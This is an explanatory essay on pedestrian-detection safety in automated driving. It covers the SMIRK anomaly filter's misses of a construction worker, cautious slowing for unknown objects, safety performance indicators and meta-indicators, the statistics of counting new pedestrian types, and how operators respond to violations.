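Under its requirements, SMIRK must reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. But the autoencoder measures only resemblance, so it can't distinguish a cone misclassified as a person from a real person who looks unlike those in the training images.

The simulator offered eight pedestrian figures, and the developers deliberately used different ones for training and testing. They trained SMIRK on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. The internal tests used another man and woman in similar clothes, and the filter added only 21 misses in those tests. The independent verification used a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker.

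Borg and colleagues report the verification results separately for men, women and children. The construction worker was the only man, so the results for men cover only him.

| Pedestrian | Missed images, detector alone | Missed images, with filter | Added by filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |

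The detector alone found the construction worker slightly more reliably than the woman. The filter then rejected him in more than 2,500 images, which account for 92% of the misses it added. The detector missed the child many times even without the filter, but in most of those cases the child was more than 80 metres away, outside the range in which SMIRK has to work.

All the misses that the filter added were within 50 metres. If the three figures appeared equally often at that range, the filter rejected the construction worker in about 9% of the images that showed him there. His work clothes seem the most likely cause, but the experiment did not isolate their effect.

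Borg and colleagues list road workers among the people who can appear in SMIRK's operational design domain. In his 2026 essay, Koopman defines an edge case as anything missing or under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. By that definition, the construction worker is an edge case for SMIRK, although any human driver would recognise him.

SMIRK makes the problem worse by permanently treating an object as an anomaly once the filter has rejected it. Without this policy, the filter could recheck a cone ten times per second and might mistake it for a person each time. But the policy also means that one wrong rejection can become a sustained miss. If the filter rejects the construction worker in the first image it checks, SMIRK will not brake for him at any point in the approach, even if it would have accepted him in every later image.

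The system tests were too few to detect this weakness, which had already appeared in the image-by-image results. Four of the 25 scripted scenarios with pedestrians used the construction worker, and SMIRK braked in all four, as well as in four variants with slightly altered speeds and distances. But with a 9% chance of rejection in the first image, eight successes in a row would happen about half the time.

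### Slowing down for anything unknown

The opposite policy is to treat unfamiliar input as a reason for caution. If the radar detects an object on a collision course and the car can't identify it, the car slows down. The construction worker's unfamiliar appearance would then reduce his risk instead of increasing it.

Rejecting unfamiliar objects is easiest to justify in a driver aid. SMIRK always brakes with full force, which can cause a rear-end collision. Its developers also assumed that a driver was watching and that other systems would deal with large animals and similar obstacles. But Borg and colleagues define the "ghosts" that its filter removes as real objects on a collision course, such as animals or traffic cones, that the detector has mistaken for people. A driverless car usually has to avoid those objects too.

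Slowing down gently is much less disruptive than emergency braking. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h slows at 2 m/s² to 30 km/h, holds that speed for 50 metres and accelerates again at the same rate. It loses about 3.5 seconds, which adds about 5% to the journey time if it happens once per kilometre. If a person becomes visible 20 metres ahead while the car is at the lower speed, the detector can miss them for 1.2 seconds before it is too late to stop. At 50 km/h, the car would hit them even if the detector found them in the first frame.

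The policy becomes impractical if the car flags too many things as unfamiliar. With ten such alarms per kilometre, it would spend most of its time at 30 km/h. The developer would then be tempted to make the filter less sensitive, and the filter might again classify the construction worker as ordinary. That could cause harm only if the detector had missed him.

Diaz and Woon (2022), in *DRSPI*, combine this kind of response with safety performance indicators. They propose calculating some indicators in the car while it drives. Each is tied to a detailed claim in the safety case, and a violation is a sign that the car may be in a situation nobody anticipated. Each indicator also has one or more "improvement mechanisms", which adjust how the car drives until the claim holds again.

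For pedestrians, one such indicator might be how long the lidar has detected a solid object ahead without a matching detection from the camera. With a threshold of three frames at ten frames per second, the car would begin to slow after 0.3 seconds. It would not need to identify the object first.

A related experiment shows how hard it is to choose the thresholds. In *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, Selva Kumar (2024) ran two driving systems side by side in the CARLA simulator and monitored them with indicators based on UL 4600. The indicators helped to identify hazards such as driving too close to the vehicle ahead, but they also raised false alarms and missed some hazards. In one scene, the two systems' object counts differed by more than the threshold because one had reported objects on the pavement. In another, both systems missed the same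 bicycle, so comparing them could not reveal the error.

Robotaxis can also request help from a remote assistant in unfamiliar situations, and Koopman considers this essential for now. But the car first has to detect that it needs help, and the assistant may then take tens of seconds to understand the scene. The car often has only a second or two to respond to a pedestrian in the road, so it has to slow down or stop by itself before an assistant can help.

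### Problems with counting types

The number of new types depends on how finely the developer divides pedestrians into types. One labeller may record the person with the disco ball as "adult carrying an object", which has been on the list for years, while another may record a new type. Over the same 100,000 encounters, a fine division might produce 400 types that appear only once and a coarse one might produce four, which would give Good–Turing estimates of one in 250 and one in 25,000. A developer who is about to exceed X could stay below it by merging types.

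Combinations make this harder, because ten kinds of clothing, five postures, six kinds of equipment and four lighting conditions already give 1,200 possible types. Koopman's 2018 slides include a person whom a detector missed because they were standing next to a light pole. For that detector, "adult beside a pole" was a type of pedestrian, though few people would think of it as one.

The best defence is to write down the list of types and the rules for extending it before counting starts, and to have someone other than the developer apply them. The rules can also use the training data, for instance by counting a pedestrian as new if the training set contains fewer than 50 people with the same combination of clothing, posture and equipment. The number 50 is arbitrary, but keeping it fixed at least makes the count comparable from month to month.

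**Repeated encounters.** Both calculations assume that encounters are independent and that future ones will involve the same mix of people, but neither assumption is quite true. A wheelchair user who crosses the same street every morning may appear 200 times in the records, which makes wheelchair users look well covered although the fleet has encountered only one. On Halloween, a fleet may encounter dozens of costumes that it will not encounter again for a year. If 100,000 encounters are only as informative as 5,000 independent ones, the upper limit after a run without new types rises from one in 33,000 to about one in 1,700.

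Counting each person once per place and day reduces the first problem. Statistics can't solve the second, because a summer's data can't show what people wear in winter, and a fleet that moves to another city encounters a different population. The developer has to start a new count after such a move.

The most serious objection is that a fleet can only count the pedestrians in its records. If those records come from the detector's own output, they leave out the types the detector always misses. Suppose the detector completely misses 80% of people of new types. A fleet that actually encounters ten new types per million km would record two, which would satisfy an indicator with X set at 3. If a software update made the detector worse, the count would fall further and the safety case would appear to improve.

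The count therefore needs a source independent of the car's detector. A second sensor or offline labelling finds some of the missed pedestrians, but not those that every model misses. To find the rest, reviewers have to watch a random sample of raw recordings, including stretches where the software reported nothing. This is slow work. If a new type appears once per 1,250 km, reviewers can expect to find about eight in 200 hours of driving at 50 km/h (10,000 km). But even a small sample can show whether the automatic count is badly wrong.

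Ratiu and colleagues address the same weakness in general terms. Their argument for using indicators is a hierarchy of claims that developers are meant to adapt to their own safety cases. The top claim is that the indicators keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. It depends on three others: that the developer has defined suitable indicators, collects and analyses violations in time, and responds effectively.

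They then list 11 ways these claims could be wrong. For example, a claim can be false even when its indicator shows no violation, and a safety case has too many claims for each to have its own indicator. As a partial remedy, they propose eight "meta-indicators" that monitor the indicators. One reports a problem when a broad claim fails without an earlier violation lower in the safety case. If a car misses a man on a skateboard for two seconds and the new-type indicator had never registered anyone like him, that indicator did not give the warning it was meant to give.

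Each of the eight reacts either to a loss, such as a crash, or to violations that the indicators have already registered, so none would reveal a missed type of pedestrian that has caused neither. Ratiu and colleagues present their argument as a first step and had not yet tested it on a real fleet.

### After a violation

An operator's response should depend first on whether the claim allows any exceptions. A single case falsifies the claim that no pedestrian in the car's path is missed for longer than the time budget. A claim about a rate can allow some incidents. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million km. When one car has such an incident, the operator has to look at the whole fleet's record to decide whether it was the one the budget allows or part of a trend.

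Suppose the fleet has driven 20 million km. If its true rate equals the budget, the chance of at least one incident in that distance is 18%, so one incident doesn't prove that the rate is too high. The chance of two or more is only 1.8%, so a second incident would be strong evidence that the rate is over budget. A single incident doesn't show that the fleet is within budget either, because the true rate could still be more than 20 times the budget. The operator would need far more distance to rule that out.

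If the safety case sets a limit of 5 new pedestrian types per million km, a fleet whose true rate is exactly 5 will meet seven or more in a given million km about a quarter of the time, but ten or more only about 3% of the time. The safety case should state in advance the distance over which the operator counts new types and how many amount to a violation. Otherwise, the operator can explain away each new type as bad luck.

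A new type deserves a response even if it stays within the budget. Koopman argues that developers should fix an edge case the first time they see it instead of waiting until it makes the news. Engineers can search old recordings for similar people, check how long the detector missed them, and add the type to the training and test data.

If the indicator is violated, Ratiu and colleagues' argument calls for an analysis of the cause and three kinds of change:

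- To operations, from lower speeds to keeping cars out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet.
- To the car, for example new software or training data.
- To the safety case and its indicators, so that they cover the hazard that was overlooked.

Restrictions usually have to come first, because retraining and testing a detector takes time. Larger fleets need them sooner. If each car drives 200 km a day, an event that happens once per million km will recur about every 100 days in a fleet of 50 cars and every five days in a fleet of 1,000.

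Suppose a recording shows that a car failed to detect a man pulling a handcart for 1.5 seconds, longer than its time budget of 1.2 seconds. He was still on the far side of the lane, and the car passed without touching him. The operator could lower the speed limit for its cars around the market where he works while engineers find out whether the cart, his bent posture or the dim morning light caused the miss. If the posture was the cause, adding pictures of handcarts to the training data will not help the car detect someone bending over a pram.

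Two of the meta-indicators apply at this stage. One is triggered when new violations arrive before the engineers have finished analysing the earlier ones, which means that the operator can't keep up and has to restrict the fleet at once. The other is triggered when the same indicator is violated again after the fix. The operator then has to assume that the engineers have not found the real cause, and keep the lower speed limit or reduce it further.
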